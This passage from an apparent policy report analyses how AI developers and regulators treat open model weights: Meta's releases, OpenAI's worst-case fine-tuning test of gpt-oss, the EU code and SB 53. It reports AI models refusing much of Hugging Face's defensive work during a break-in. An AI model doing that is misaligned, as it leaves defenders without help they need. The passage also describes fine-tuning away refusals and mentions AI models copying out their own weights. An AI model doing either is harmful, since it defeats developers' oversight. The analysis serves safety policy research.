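Zuckerberg also wants leading developers to give the US government intermediate checkpoints, which are copies of a model's weights saved during training, so that officials can find and repair weaknesses in critical systems before the public gets the model. Commitment 3 does not forbid this, since the developer would be sharing the weights on purpose. But every agency that received a checkpoint would hold a copy worth stealing, and the model might not yet have been trained to refuse harmful requests. The essay does not discuss how the agencies would protect the checkpoints.

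Zuckerberg also announced a change that could make release decisions more credible. He wrote that no one person, himself included, should decide how to deploy superintelligence, and that Meta's independent board of directors would gain the power to approve the safety criteria for releases and review whether each model meets them. This goes further than the April framework, which left the decision with Wang and a director working under him. But the board remains an internal check. As Zuckerberg acknowledged, he still controls Meta, and directors who displeased him might not stay on the board for long.

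### Safety and commercial motives

Between April and October Meta went from withholding the weights of one Muse model to publishing those of a later one. If danger alone had determined both decisions, the later model should have been less dangerous to publish. But it was probably more capable. Fortune (2026) described Muse Spark 1.2 in August as Meta's most advanced model on the market. The additional safety training might have made it less dangerous, but only until somebody fine-tuned that training away. Meta may also have removed dangerous knowledge, or found that its April tests had been too cautious, but it did not say so in either announcement.

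In the essay, Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would resume open releases "now that Meta Superintelligence Labs are up and running", a reason for the timing that has nothing to do with risk. This suggests that the pause had at least as much to do with rebuilding the company's AI division as with the results of safety tests.

He was more explicit about competition, saying he wanted the United States and its allies to lead in open models, which he expected to account for a large share of the world's AI use. He also complained that American developers faced more restrictions on training data than foreign ones. Fortune interpreted the announcement as a challenge to the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Moonshot. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) treated it as a new attempt to rescue a struggling AI strategy.

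The state of the market supports these interpretations. Lambert (2026) estimated in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed* that without Muse Spark Open and a model from the American startup Reflection, more than twenty Chinese open-weight models would have been better than the best Western one. Meta could therefore become the leading American publisher of weights without releasing its best model. It published Muse Spark 1.2 three days after launching Muse Wonder, under a licence with "limited commercial terms" that lets many developers, though evidently not all, use the model for free.

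There is also a safety case for the same sequence. A developer that publishes only its second-best model has had time to observe that model in use, and defenders have had time to prepare. If stronger Chinese weights are already available, an American model slightly behind them adds less to the danger. This last argument rests more on common sense than on Meta's April framework, which measures a model against a world without frontier AI. If Meta relied on the argument in October, the company returned to the kind of comparison it had dropped in the spring.

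The order of the releases cannot show whether commercial strategy or safety drove Meta's decision, because both favour publishing a model once it is no longer the best. Based on Meta's statements, commercial strategy explains the timing better. Safety may well have determined the conditions, such as the extra training and perhaps part of the nine-week wait. Comparing what the April and October models could do after the same fine-tuning would provide much better evidence than either announcement. Under its own framework, Meta should have run such tests on any model whose weights it considered releasing.

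## OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia and Zhipu: other signatories that publish weights

OpenAI ran a test of this kind in 2025, before it published the weights of gpt-oss. OpenAI, Mistral, Nvidia and Zhipu (now Z.AI) have all agreed to at least one text that protects unreleased weights, and all four have since published the weights of large models. The wording left them as free to do so as Meta was. They differ mainly in how much they have disclosed about how they make that decision.

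| Company | White House commitments | Seoul commitments | Safety framework | Open-weight models of 2025 and 2026 include |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | July 2023 | May 2024 | Published | gpt-oss (August 2025) |
| Mistral | No | May 2024 | None found | Large 3 (December 2025), Large 4 (October 2026) |
| Nvidia | September 2023 | February 2025 | Published | Nemotron 3 (from December 2025) |
| Zhipu | No | May 2024 | None found | GLM-4.5 (July 2025), GLM-5 and GLM-5.3 (2026) |

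### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

Developers of open-weight models had usually estimated a model's danger by counting how often it refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) objected that this measures only the version the developer uploads, which a determined attacker will retrain. Before the company released gpt-oss, they therefore tried to make it as dangerous as they could, using a nearly final version of gpt-oss-120b, the larger of the two models.

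The researchers assumed a technically skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing and could retrain a finished model, but could not build an equally good one from scratch. They made one version of gpt-oss that almost never refused, and trained other versions further in biology and in cybersecurity with OpenAI's own best methods. OpenAI's framework also tracks the danger of models that improve themselves, but the researchers left that out because they thought gpt-oss was far from the relevant threshold and that a little extra training would not bring it much closer.

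OpenAI compared the retrained gpt-oss with its closed model o3 and with three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It had already placed o3 below the "High" level of its framework. In biology, a model reaches that level if it can give novices meaningful help to create known biological threats. If the retrained gpt-oss could do no more than o3, it was presumably below that level too. The comparison with the Chinese models showed how much help an attacker could already get from models available for download.

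In OpenAI's biology tests, the retrained model beat o3 by one point on a test of tacit laboratory knowledge and did worse on the rest. In further tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, it was on average about level with o3 and 3 to 5 points ahead of DeepSeek's model with a web browser. It was generally the strongest of the open models, though on most of OpenAI's tests at least one Chinese model scored at or near gpt-oss as released. The retrained model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

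The extra training did little to improve the model's hacking ability. On professional-level hacking puzzles, its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. In five simulated computer networks, no model completed any task without hints from the researchers. The retrained model failed mostly because of ordinary errors, such as managing its time badly or abandoning a promising approach, which more training in hacking did not fix.

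Limiting a model's training data is a protection that remains after its weights are published. When OpenAI trained gpt-oss, it filtered out hazardous material and also roughly halved the amount of text from several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability trained without the halving, and found no clear difference in biology. The halving therefore seems to have had very little effect, although removing a subject more thoroughly may still work.

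Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add slightly to what attackers could do in biology but would not substantially advance the frontier. They wrote that these findings "contributed to our decision to release the model". OpenAI made the decision through a broader process that also considers how an attack might unfold and what safeguards are available.

### Objections to the test

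Comparing gpt-oss with the closed model o3 makes the safety margin look larger than it was. In July 2025, shortly before the release, OpenAI had begun to treat a newer product, ChatGPT Agent, as High in biology. A model about as capable as o3 was therefore close to the strongest that OpenAI considered safe to publish, and in the SecureBio tests the retrained gpt-oss was about level with o3. The classification of o3 was also OpenAI's own.

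The comparison with Chinese models is open to Stelling and colleagues' criticism of measuring risk against competitors. Wallace and colleagues gave this comparison more weight than OpenAI had in earlier releases, because a developer can do little after releasing the weights. They also acknowledged that a series of small steps could bring open models to the High level, and recommended considering the absolute level of risk as well, which OpenAI did using o3.

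The comparison was unfair to gpt-oss in one respect, because the researchers tested it at its worst, after retraining, but did not retrain the Chinese models. The scores therefore probably overstate how much gpt-oss added to the tools available to attackers.

The researchers may also have missed the true worst case. Their training data was fairly small, their software tools were simple, and they did not try restoring the biology texts that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker with the weights has unlimited time to improve on their work. Tools for running AI agents have improved greatly since August 2025, and people can use the new ones on copies of gpt-oss they downloaded then. A worst-case test of open weights therefore needs a margin for methods not yet invented, and Wallace and colleagues did not estimate one.

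The study also leaves unclear what OpenAI would do with a model that failed. Wallace and colleagues expected that even small open models might reach the High level if progress continued, and wrote that safe releases would then probably need new methods, such as ways to stop users from training a model for certain tasks. Casper and colleagues' review suggests that such methods are not ready. If that is still true when a model fails the test, the obvious course is to keep its weights closed, but the study does not commit OpenAI to doing so.

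Despite these weaknesses, the study gives outsiders a specific result to debate, from a test that none of the voluntary texts expressly requires. In October 2025, OpenAI released two more open-weight models, called gpt-oss-safeguard, which are versions of gpt-oss that classify content according to a policy the user supplies.

### Mistral

The French developer Mistral was one of the first sixteen companies to accept the Seoul commitments, so it should have published a safety framework by February 2025. It had not done so by 3 June 2026, the last day covered by the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). Seven experts graded nine AI companies for the index and ranked Mistral last. A web search in early December 2026 also found no framework. Mistral has signed the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI and may have rules that it keeps private, but the companies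 at Seoul promised a public document.

Mistral would have explained in that document how it protects unreleased weights. The subject is relevant to the company because RAND counted one of Mistral's early models among the known leaks.

Outsiders can only infer Mistral's rules for publishing weights from the models it releases. The encyclopedia entry *Mistral AI* lists two speech models from February 2026, one under a permissive open licence and the other proprietary. Mistral evidently decides model by model, and for products like these its reasons are more likely commercial than safety-related.

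On 6 October 2026, Mistral opened a preview of its largest release, the trillion-parameter Large 4, and said the weights would follow by the end of the month. In the meantime, cybersecurity companies, selected partners and state authorities would attack the model to find its faults, using a version with "reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities". Few open-weight developers have described such serious testing. But Mistral announced the release date before the testers had finished, and did not name a result that would have delayed the release.

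Mistral also kept training the model during those weeks. Nolan (2026) reports in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model* that the model's score on a test of coding agents rose from 28% to 41% between the preview and the release on 29 October. The published model was therefore noticeably more capable than the one testers first received.

The main safety figure in Mistral's release post is a refusal rate. Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious requests about hacking, more than any other open model Mistral measured. The figure is useful to a business that will run the model without retraining it. As a guide to what a criminal could do with the model, it has the flaw that Wallace and colleagues described, because it applies only until somebody retrains Large 4.

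The gap matters more for Large 4 than it would have for gpt-oss. OpenAI could point out that gpt-oss was bad at hacking even after special training, whereas Mistral advertises hacking-related skill as a strength. The preview version of Large 4 solved 93% of the exercises in Cybench, a set of 40 drawn from security competitions, and scored higher than any other model on a test of reproducing and then repairing real software flaws. Mistral could reply that attackers gain little from one more such model, since its own chart of a broader cybersecurity index shows DeepSeek's open-weight V4.1 Flash at 57% and Large 4 at 51%. That reply is reasonable for this release, though it again relies on what competitors have already published.

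Mistral's case for openness is based on the same skills. Defenders often have to prove that a flaw is real before they can fix it, and closed models may refuse to help because the work resembles an attack. Users can also lose access to a closed model. In June 2026, a US export-control order forced Anthropic to suspend two of its models for nearly three weeks. Pierre Stock, Mistral's vice-president of science, told Nolan that once weights are public "it's impossible to cut off access". That is an advantage for a hospital or a bank, but it also means Mistral could not cut off an attacker.

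### Nvidia

Nvidia joined the Seoul commitments only days before the Paris summit (MLex, 2025), but unlike Mistral it has published a framework. The version in effect since August 2025, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), covers systems ranging from cameras that count stock in shops to general-purpose models.

Nvidia's staff score a product on its purpose, its abilities and how independently it acts, and the highest of the three scores determines which of five risk categories it falls into. A frontier model belongs in the top category, which requires a detailed assessment and approval from an independent committee. The framework's example is Nvidia's own AI ethics committee, so "independent" appears to mean separate from the team that built the model. The framework does not set a level of danger at which the committee must refuse approval.

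In the detailed assessment, engineers score each hazard from 1 to 64 by multiplying ratings for how likely it is, how severe it is, and how hard it is to detect or predict. They then score it again with their safeguards in place. In the worked example, the risk of a model spreading disinformation falls from 49 to 5. (No combination of the permitted values gives 49, so the figure is presumably a placeholder.) Two of the three safeguards behind this reduction are a filter that blocks harmful requests and a limit on how often people can use the model. Whoever runs the model controls both, so someone who downloads the weights can leave them out, and much of the reduction would then disappear.

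Simkin and colleagues write that there are "fewer opportunities to mitigate potential risks" when people can download a model, and that Nvidia has to consider the deployment strategy carefully. But the framework contains no separate test or stricter score for downloadable models. Several of its remedies assume that Nvidia still controls the model, including the last resort of withdrawing it from the market and deleting it. Another restricts how customers retrain a frontier model with Nvidia's own fine-tuning software, which does not affect anyone who uses different software.

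The framework is more specific about securing weights. It initially allows only essential staff to access the weights of a model with frontier capabilities, under rigorous security, which fits the White House commitment well.

It is unclear how often the frontier provisions apply. Simkin and colleagues define a frontier model as one that exceeds the most advanced existing models, while the Seoul definition also includes models that match them. Simkin and colleagues add that Nvidia was not developing any frontier models at the time. Nvidia (2025) announced the Nemotron 3 family of models that December, in three sizes, along with training data and software. In 2026, Nvidia described the largest, Nemotron 3 Ultra, as having "frontier-level intelligence", and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that a new coalition of AI laboratories would develop "frontier open models", the first of which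 will underpin Nemotron 4.

Advertising doesn't reliably show capability, and a model can match the frontier without exceeding it, so Nvidia could stand by both its marketing and its framework. The Seoul definition makes that harder, because a model with frontier-level intelligence sounds much like one that matches the frontier. Nemotron 3 Ultra might also belong in the top category for its wide range of abilities, whether or not Nvidia calls it a frontier model. A published assessment of the model under the framework would settle the question.

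### Zhipu

Like Mistral, Zhipu had published no framework by 3 June 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute. Unlike Mistral, it answered the institute's questionnaire. It ranked fifth of the nine companies, and the institute attributed its grade more to Chinese regulation than to the company's own initiative. In October 2025, Zhipu's chief executive, Peng Zhang, signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until the public supports it and scientists broadly agree that it is safe.

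The framework by Tse and colleagues, which Zhipu helped to write, may be a step towards a release rule. It deals directly with the problem of open weights, which Nvidia's framework and Mistral's announcements don't cover in any depth. But such guidance becomes a release rule only when the company says which results would stop it from releasing its next model's weights.

Zhipu's models are capable enough for its publishing of weights to matter. Nolan reports that GLM-5.3 was widely thought to be the best open model before Large 4. Mistral found in its tests that GLM-5.3 refused 87% of malicious hacking requests, although the figure deserves some caution because Mistral is a competitor.

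Hugging Face's use of a Zhipu model is also the best recent example of how open weights can help defenders. During a test in July 2026, OpenAI models broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a model-hosting site. According to Nolan, Hugging Face's staff asked Anthropic's models to help them respond, but the models refused much of the work. The staff then switched to an open model from Zhipu.

The incident is good evidence that refusals can hurt defenders in an emergency, but weaker evidence that only published weights can solve the problem, because a closed developer could give trusted defenders a less restricted version. Mistral did this for its partners during the preview of Large 4, before anyone could download the weights. However, the developer has to approve the defender in time, which is hard during a break-in.

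### What outsiders can predict

Suppose each of the four companies finished a model that, after hostile fine-tuning, could guide a novice through making a known biological weapon. OpenAI has a published method for detecting this capability and a named level that the model would have reached. Its leadership could still accept the risk, but critics could compare the decision with the company's test of gpt-oss and demand an explanation.

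Nvidia would probably send the model to a committee, provided that somebody thought to test it after fine-tuning. Its public framework shows who would decide but gives little idea of the likely decision. Outsiders don't know who would decide at Mistral or Zhipu. Either company might have good private rules for such a case and might refuse to publish the model, but outsiders could not know this before the weights appeared.

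Most of the objections to OpenAI's gpt-oss study come from details that Wallace and colleagues disclosed themselves. A developer that publishes only a refusal rate gives critics much less to work with. The promise to publish a framework was supposed to reduce the advantage of disclosing less, but Mistral and Zhipu have gone well over a year without keeping that promise. Neither has faced any penalty, and both have kept releasing weights.

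## Released weights in the rules of 2025 and 2026

No government could enforce the Seoul deadline that Mistral and Zhipu missed. The European Union's AI Act, with its 2025 code of practice, and California's SB 53 came later and have legal force. Both limit the duty to guard weights to unreleased ones, as the White House commitments did in 2023, but they also call for the largest developers to assess a model's dangers before publishing its weights. In 2026 the US government set up a voluntary review of the most capable models before their release. People briefed on the review say it excludes all open-weight models.

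### The EU code of practice

The AI Act sets duties for companies that offer general-purpose AI models in Europe. Companies may sign the code of practice, published on 10 July 2025, which describes one way to meet these duties, or show in another way that they comply. The code's safety and security chapter, available in full as the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, applies only to models with "systemic risk", the Act's category for the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The experts who led the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have such models. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the duties took effect on 2 August 2025. The European Commission could enforce them a year later, for example by demanding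 access to a model or ordering its recall.

The chapter still applies to a model whose weights are published. *Code of Practice* (Zacherl, 2025), an unofficial copy of the whole code by one of its drafters, includes a rule that lets developers skip some of the code's documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence. This exemption does not cover models with systemic risk.

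Signatories commit to protecting their models against theft, unauthorised access and unauthorised release. Each company sets a security goal that names the attackers its defences should stop, which must include insiders and hostile outsiders not working for a state. The glossary describes these outsiders as about ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on the attack, with major hacking infrastructure but no existing access to the company. They are close to the attackers that RAND's SL3 should stop. The chapter does not explicitly list state-backed groups, but a company must add any other attackers it expects, given how capable its models are or will become. Each company judges for itself whether to add state-backed groups, though one with some of the world's best models could hardly claim that foreign governments would take no interest in them.

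The definition of insiders is broader than in the voluntary texts. It includes AI models that might copy out their own weights and also covers accidental leaks.

An appendix lists the protections for unreleased weights in more detail than any of the three voluntary texts. Among other things, companies will:

- keep a register of every device and location that holds a copy
- set alarms for copying to devices outside their control
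- encrypt stored weights and decrypt them only into temporary memory
- check at least every six months which people and programs have access
- run background checks on staff and contractors who might reach the weights

A company may replace any of these measures with another that achieves the same purpose. An outsider with access to the company's records could still check most of them, which is hard to do with the White House commitment's "appropriately secure environment". The chapter also requires a company to report the theft of a model's weights in a serious breach. The company must send a first report within five days of learning of the theft to the AI Office, the Commission department that enforces these rules. The White House and Seoul texts did not require companies to disclose such a theft.

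### When the duty to guard weights ends

Under the code, a company must protect a model's weights "until its parameters [weights] are made publicly available for download or securely deleted". This wording settles two questions the White House left open in 2023. The duty continues when a company sells access to a closed model, because customers still cannot download the weights. It also continues when a company shares the weights with approved researchers, as Meta did with the first LLaMA, because that is not a public download.

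The code does not specify who has to make the weights available. If a thief posted them online, the duty would lapse for that model, but the company could still have broken the code through the weak security that allowed the theft.

A model is also exempt from the security rules if its capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one model that anyone can download. The reasoning is that a thief gains little by stealing a weak model when a better one is free. Suppose the best downloadable model scores 60 on a test of general ability, and that all the models below have systemic risk:

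| Model | Must the company secure the weights? | Must the company assess the risk before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Closed model scoring 50 | No, because a better one is free | Yes |
| Closed model scoring 70 | Yes, until it deletes the weights | Yes |
| Model scoring 70 that the company will publish next month | Yes, until publication | Yes |
| The same model after publication | No | Already done, but monitoring continues |

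The code's exemption resembles the scope clause of the July 2023 White House commitments, which left out every model behind the industry frontier, but the code's version is narrower. It compares a model with the best open model rather than the best overall, so fewer models qualify. It also removes only the security rules, whereas models outside the White House scope were also exempt from red-teaming and public reporting.

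However, the chapter does not define "inferior", and one overall score can hide a dangerous ability. A closed model might score 50 overall but answer questions about pathogens far better than an open model that scores 60, so criminals would still have good reason to steal it. The chapter's introduction says all its rules should be read in light of their purpose, which is to assess and reduce systemic risk. On that basis, the company should compare dangerous abilities separately and keep protecting the closed model, although the exemption itself does not say so.

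The threshold also rises whenever someone releases the weights of a stronger model. If a developer released weights that scored 75, the code would that same day stop requiring protection for the closed model scoring 70. The weights need not come from a signatory or be released on purpose, so a leak at one company could end the duty at several others, though most of them would presumably keep guarding their weights for commercial reasons.

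### What the code requires before publication

A signatory may place a model on the market only after completing a full risk assessment and finding the risks acceptable. Publishing weights counts as giving access to a model. The chapter's examples of safety measures include withholding the weights from public download at first, while the signatory watches how a smaller group uses the model.

The most important difference from the voluntary texts is that the code mentions fine-tuning. Safeguards must be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure (e.g. fine-tuning attacks or jailbreaking)". Jailbreaking means using prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Companies must also take account of how they will release the model. Testers must be at least as good at drawing out a model's abilities as the criminals in the company's threat scenarios. The company must also leave a safety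 margin in case people disable the safeguards.

The model in the Seoul section's example gave 15 dangerous answers behind filters, 60 when downloaded and 900 after fine-tuning. Under the White House, G7 and Seoul texts, a company could publish that model based on the 60, or even the 15. The EU code requires a downloadable model's safeguards to withstand fine-tuning, so the company would have to base its decision on a figure close to 900.

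A company that releases the weights of a model it already sells also could not easily reuse an assessment of the closed version. The code allows signatories to skip outside testing for a model that is no riskier than one they have already assessed, but not if known differences in the safeguards could materially increase the risk. Releasing the weights creates such a difference, because the developer's filters no longer apply.

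Under the code, each company defines its own risk tiers, which must be measurable and based on what the model can do, and explains which risks it accepts. The code sets no level of danger above which weights must stay private. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, shows what a strict version could look like. One of its tiers covers models that could guide non-experts through making chemical or biological weapons capable of killing more than 100 people, and a company following the template would not release the weights of such a model openly. METR adds that the code does not prescribe these tiers and that developers may choose others.

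The template measures that tier by comparison with Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think, three closed models from 2025 whose developers could not rule out that the models had reached it. The best open-weight models now have much greater general ability than the closed models of mid-2025. A developer that adopted METR's tier today would therefore need good evidence, probably from filtered training data, that its new model was weaker in biology than its general ability suggests.

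The AI Office does not approve releases, but it receives a report by the time the model goes on the market. The report includes a detailed justification of why the risks are acceptable and the conditions under which they would no longer be. The office can let a company acting in good faith send the full report up to 15 business days late, as long as the justification arrives on time. This delay is harmless for a closed model, but if the weights are published, regulators may first see the test results three weeks after the release became permanent.

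The remedies have a similar limitation. When a risk turns out to be unacceptable, the developer should restrict, withdraw or recall the model "as necessary", but neither the developer nor the Commission can do that with weights people have already downloaded. The quality of the assessment before the upload therefore limits how well the code's requirements can work for published weights.

### California's SB 53

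California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine. The State Senate office behind the bill described it in a press release as a way to codify the voluntary commitments of developers such as Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, and the bill's treatment of weights fits that description.

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in the AGORA database of AI laws, gives the full text of SB 53. The law's main duties fall on "large frontier developers", which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Each must publish and follow a safety framework that describes its approach to ten subjects. One subject is the cybersecurity practices the developer uses to "secure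 unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties".

This clause requires a company to describe its security practices but sets no minimum level of security, so an honest description of modest practices would satisfy it. It is still stronger than White House commitment 3 in one respect, because a company that fails to follow its own framework can face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, though only the state's attorney general can bring the case. Outsiders may not learn much from the description, since a company can remove details to protect its trade secrets or cybersecurity as long as it explains in general terms what it removed and why.

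The word "modification" is an addition to the 2023 wording. It covers an intruder who secretly alters a model without copying it, for example to make it write insecure code. The text does not define "unreleased", and neither do the White House and Seoul texts.

Unlike the Seoul text, SB 53 defines "deploy": to make a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software". Publishing weights allows all of these, so it is clearly deployment. The definition excludes giving a model to outsiders mainly so that they can develop or evaluate it. A company that sends weights to academic testers has therefore not deployed the model, and the weights are presumably still unreleased.

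Under the law, a large developer that decides to publish weights must describe in its framework how it reviews its risk assessments and the adequacy of its safeguards as part of the decision to deploy. The developer must also publish a report on the model that summarizes the assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. The report may appear at the same time as the weights, as under White House commitment 6.

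SB 53 does not forbid releasing weights. A company could report that its model poses a serious risk and publish the weights anyway, unless its own framework rules that out. The law also doesn't mention testing after fine-tuning, but it defines a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable", and it is foreseeable that people who download weights will retrain them. Because the law bans misleading statements about catastrophic risk, a developer that assessed only the version that still refuses harmful requests would have to defend that choice.

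Under SB 53, a developer cannot excuse publishing a dangerous model by pointing to a competitor's open-weight model that gives the same answers. Information from a model does not count towards catastrophic risk if people can find it in much the same form elsewhere, such as in textbooks or on websites, but the other source must be something "other than a foundation model" (a general-purpose AI model). Stelling and colleagues feared that comparisons with competitors' models would lower standards across the industry.

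SB 53 requires a large developer that materially changes its framework to publish a justification within 30 days. The law had been in effect for three months when Meta dropped "Do not release" from its framework. If SB 53 covers that document, the attorney general could ask whether calling the new version "more rigorous" counts as a justification. The law does not specify how detailed a justification must be.

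SB 53 imposes few further duties once weights are public. Developers must report an incident in which unauthorised access to, modification of, or theft of a model's weights leads to death or injury. This duty is not limited to unreleased weights. Someone who retrains a downloaded model in breach of its licence has arguably modified it without authorisation, so the developer might have to report a resulting death to the state. That reading is untested, and the developer would first have to find out which model the person had used.

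Developers that cross the computing threshold but earn less than $500 million a year have much lighter duties. Their reports must give basic facts such as the release date, supported languages and intended uses, but need not cover risk or security. A startup could publish the weights of a frontier model on those terms. The legislature recognised in the bill that smaller companies' models might one day pose catastrophic risks, which might require another law.

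### The US order of June 2026

President Trump's order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, is narrower than the European and Californian rules because its review concerns only hacking. Officials had to create a classified test of models' cybersecurity abilities and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify. Officials also had to work with the industry to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to other "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

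The order states that it does not authorise any mandatory licence for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of AI models. It does not distinguish between open and closed models, so that distinction must have come from the officials who wrote the framework.

They finished it by the start of August and presented it to selected companies at the White House on 4 August, but did not publish it. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) points out that the order classifies the test and the threshold, but not the framework. An official replied that the government did not have to broadcast everything unclassified.

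The public therefore knows about the framework's contents only from people who were briefed on it and spoke anonymously. Axios published the fullest account. In the POLITICO article *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*, Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett (2026) separately confirmed the exemption with three people familiar with the policy. For *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, Nolan (2026) spoke to another person familiar with the briefing.

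| Reported content of the framework | Reported by |
|---|---|
| It covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks | Axios |
| It does not cover open models | Axios; Dahlkamp and colleagues |
| "State of the art" and "national security risk" have no clear definition | Axios; Nolan |
| During the review, developers or officials keep the model in a high-security environment and log in detail who uses it | Axios |
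| Employees have only limited access to the model during the review | Axios |
| Nothing in the framework restricts open models once they have been released | Axios |

The exemption is the best-supported of these details. Information about the security measures comes mainly from one outlet's sources, and the account leaves some questions open, such as whose employees have limited access. Nolan takes them to be the developer's own staff, and such a limit would stop a company from making full use of its new model while the government examines it.

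It is also unclear how the framework identifies an open model before release, when every model's weights are still private. Officials presumably go by the developer's plans. Under the reported definition, a model like Muse Spark 1.2, which Meta sold before it published the weights, could qualify for review at its first launch. If Meta had planned to publish the weights on the first day, the model would have been exempt, although the release would have been riskier.

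### Reasons for leaving out open models

The White House has not explained the exclusion. Tech Brew's *The White House sets open weights free* suggests two reasons. One is that anyone can strip the safeguards from downloaded weights, so a government safety review would achieve little. The other, which Tech Brew considers more important, is that the administration wants American companies to publish more open models and compete with the cheap and increasingly capable ones from China. In an interview, National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross said the administration was "extremely interested in looking at ways to build US open source".

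The argument about safeguards is weak against this kind of review. The classified test measures a model's cybersecurity abilities, so removing the model's refusals after release does not change the result if the testers had already removed them. Since safeguards will not last, there is more reason to test the underlying abilities carefully before releasing the weights. The argument would be sound against a review that only checked how often a model refuses.

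The wish for more American open models explains the exclusion better, though this is an inference from officials' general statements. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*, Kyle Chan of Brookings similarly said the administration seemed "more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of competition from Chinese AI models". Jensen Huang of Nvidia, a leading American publisher of weights, had met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before the briefing, but no report shows he asked for the exemption.

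The exclusion of open models in August may also have mattered less than it sounds. Dahlkamp and colleagues noted that open models did not yet match the abilities of the top American closed ones, so a threshold set at the state of the art would have left out most open models anyway. If officials reasoned this way, though, they did not need a separate exemption, and the exemption will matter as soon as an open model reaches the threshold.

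### Criticism and possible changes

Nolan observed that the exclusion seems to leave out the models Washington worries about most, the open-weight releases of Alibaba, DeepSeek and Moonshot. The lobbyist Joseph Hoefer replied in Axios that the framework was never the right tool for Chinese models, because it relies on developers who want to cooperate with the US government. He is right that no voluntary American review would have reached those models. But that does not explain why the framework exempts American open models, whose developers might well have cooperated.

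Some companies that the exemption was supposed to help also objected. According to Nolan, developers of open-weight models were unsure whether they could submit a model voluntarily. Some feared that customers would prefer closed models that appeared to have government approval. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised the Biden White House on AI, thought the treatment of open models could help Chinese developers. These fears depend on whether customers treat a review as a sign of quality. Nobody outside the process can see what a model must do to pass.

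The secrecy has drawn criticism from left and right. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) notes that companies, researchers and allied governments outside the process have to guess how it works. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told the Daily Signal, a conservative news site, that there might be good reasons to classify the test but none to hide how the programme works. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported in September that more than 25 organisations had asked the White House to publish the framework. Officials had generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the preview, although Meta and Nvidia, which both publish weights, attended the August meeting.

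The exemption may not last. In July, before officials had finished the framework, Semafor's *White House not ruling out action on open-source AI models* (2026) reported that the administration might take further action because of concerns about China. According to the Daily Signal's sources, officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a Chinese summary of American press reports, adds that open models exempt at first might face review if their abilities advance sharply.

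In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) still listed the choice of models as an unanswered question, because the White House had not published the framework. A news search in early December 2026 found no report that the White House had since published the text or extended the framework to open models. The reported exemption therefore appears to stand, but the only public evidence for it is people's accounts of a meeting four months earlier.

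### Guarding weights and reviewing models

Limiting a security duty to unreleased weights makes sense, because security cannot protect a file that everyone can already download. The EU code and SB 53 lose little protection by including this limit, since both also have risk rules that apply to a model before its developer publishes the weights.

Exempting open models from a review before release needs a different justification, because at that stage an open-weight model is as private as a closed one and its developer can still decide to keep it private. Suppose two companies each finish a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in hospital software. The first plans to sell access, so it gives the model to the government for 30 days. Trusted partners then use it to find and repair the flaws, and if criminals later sign up for the service, the company can ban them. The second company plans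 to publish the weights, so its model is exempt from the review. Hospitals and criminals get the model at the same time, and nobody can revoke the criminals' access.

The exemption does less harm if the second company arranges its own preview for defenders, as Mistral did with Large 4. The government could not have stopped the release anyway, because the framework is voluntary and the order rules out a licence. But the framework does give defenders time to prepare, which they need most when a release is permanent. Officials could promise not to restrict open models after release, as they reportedly have, and still invite developers to submit them beforehand.

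## Is the exception for released weights a loophole?

The three voluntary texts require less of a company before a release than the EU code and SB 53 do, so critics can object that the company is still free to openly release the weights it has promised to protect.

Suppose a company has agreed to follow all three texts and has just finished a model more capable than any on the market. The weights could reach criminals in five ways, and the table shows whether each would breach the texts.

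| Event | White House commitments | Hiroshima code | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hackers steal the weights before launch | Only if the company neglected its safeguards | Only if its security did not suit the risks | Only if the company neglected its safeguards |
| An employee leaks them | Only if the company neglected its insider threat programme | Only if the company neglected its insider threat programme | Only if the company neglected its insider safeguards |
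| A research partner leaks them | Unclear, because sharing them may count as release | Only if the company let the partner store them carelessly | Unclear, because the text does not define "unreleased" |
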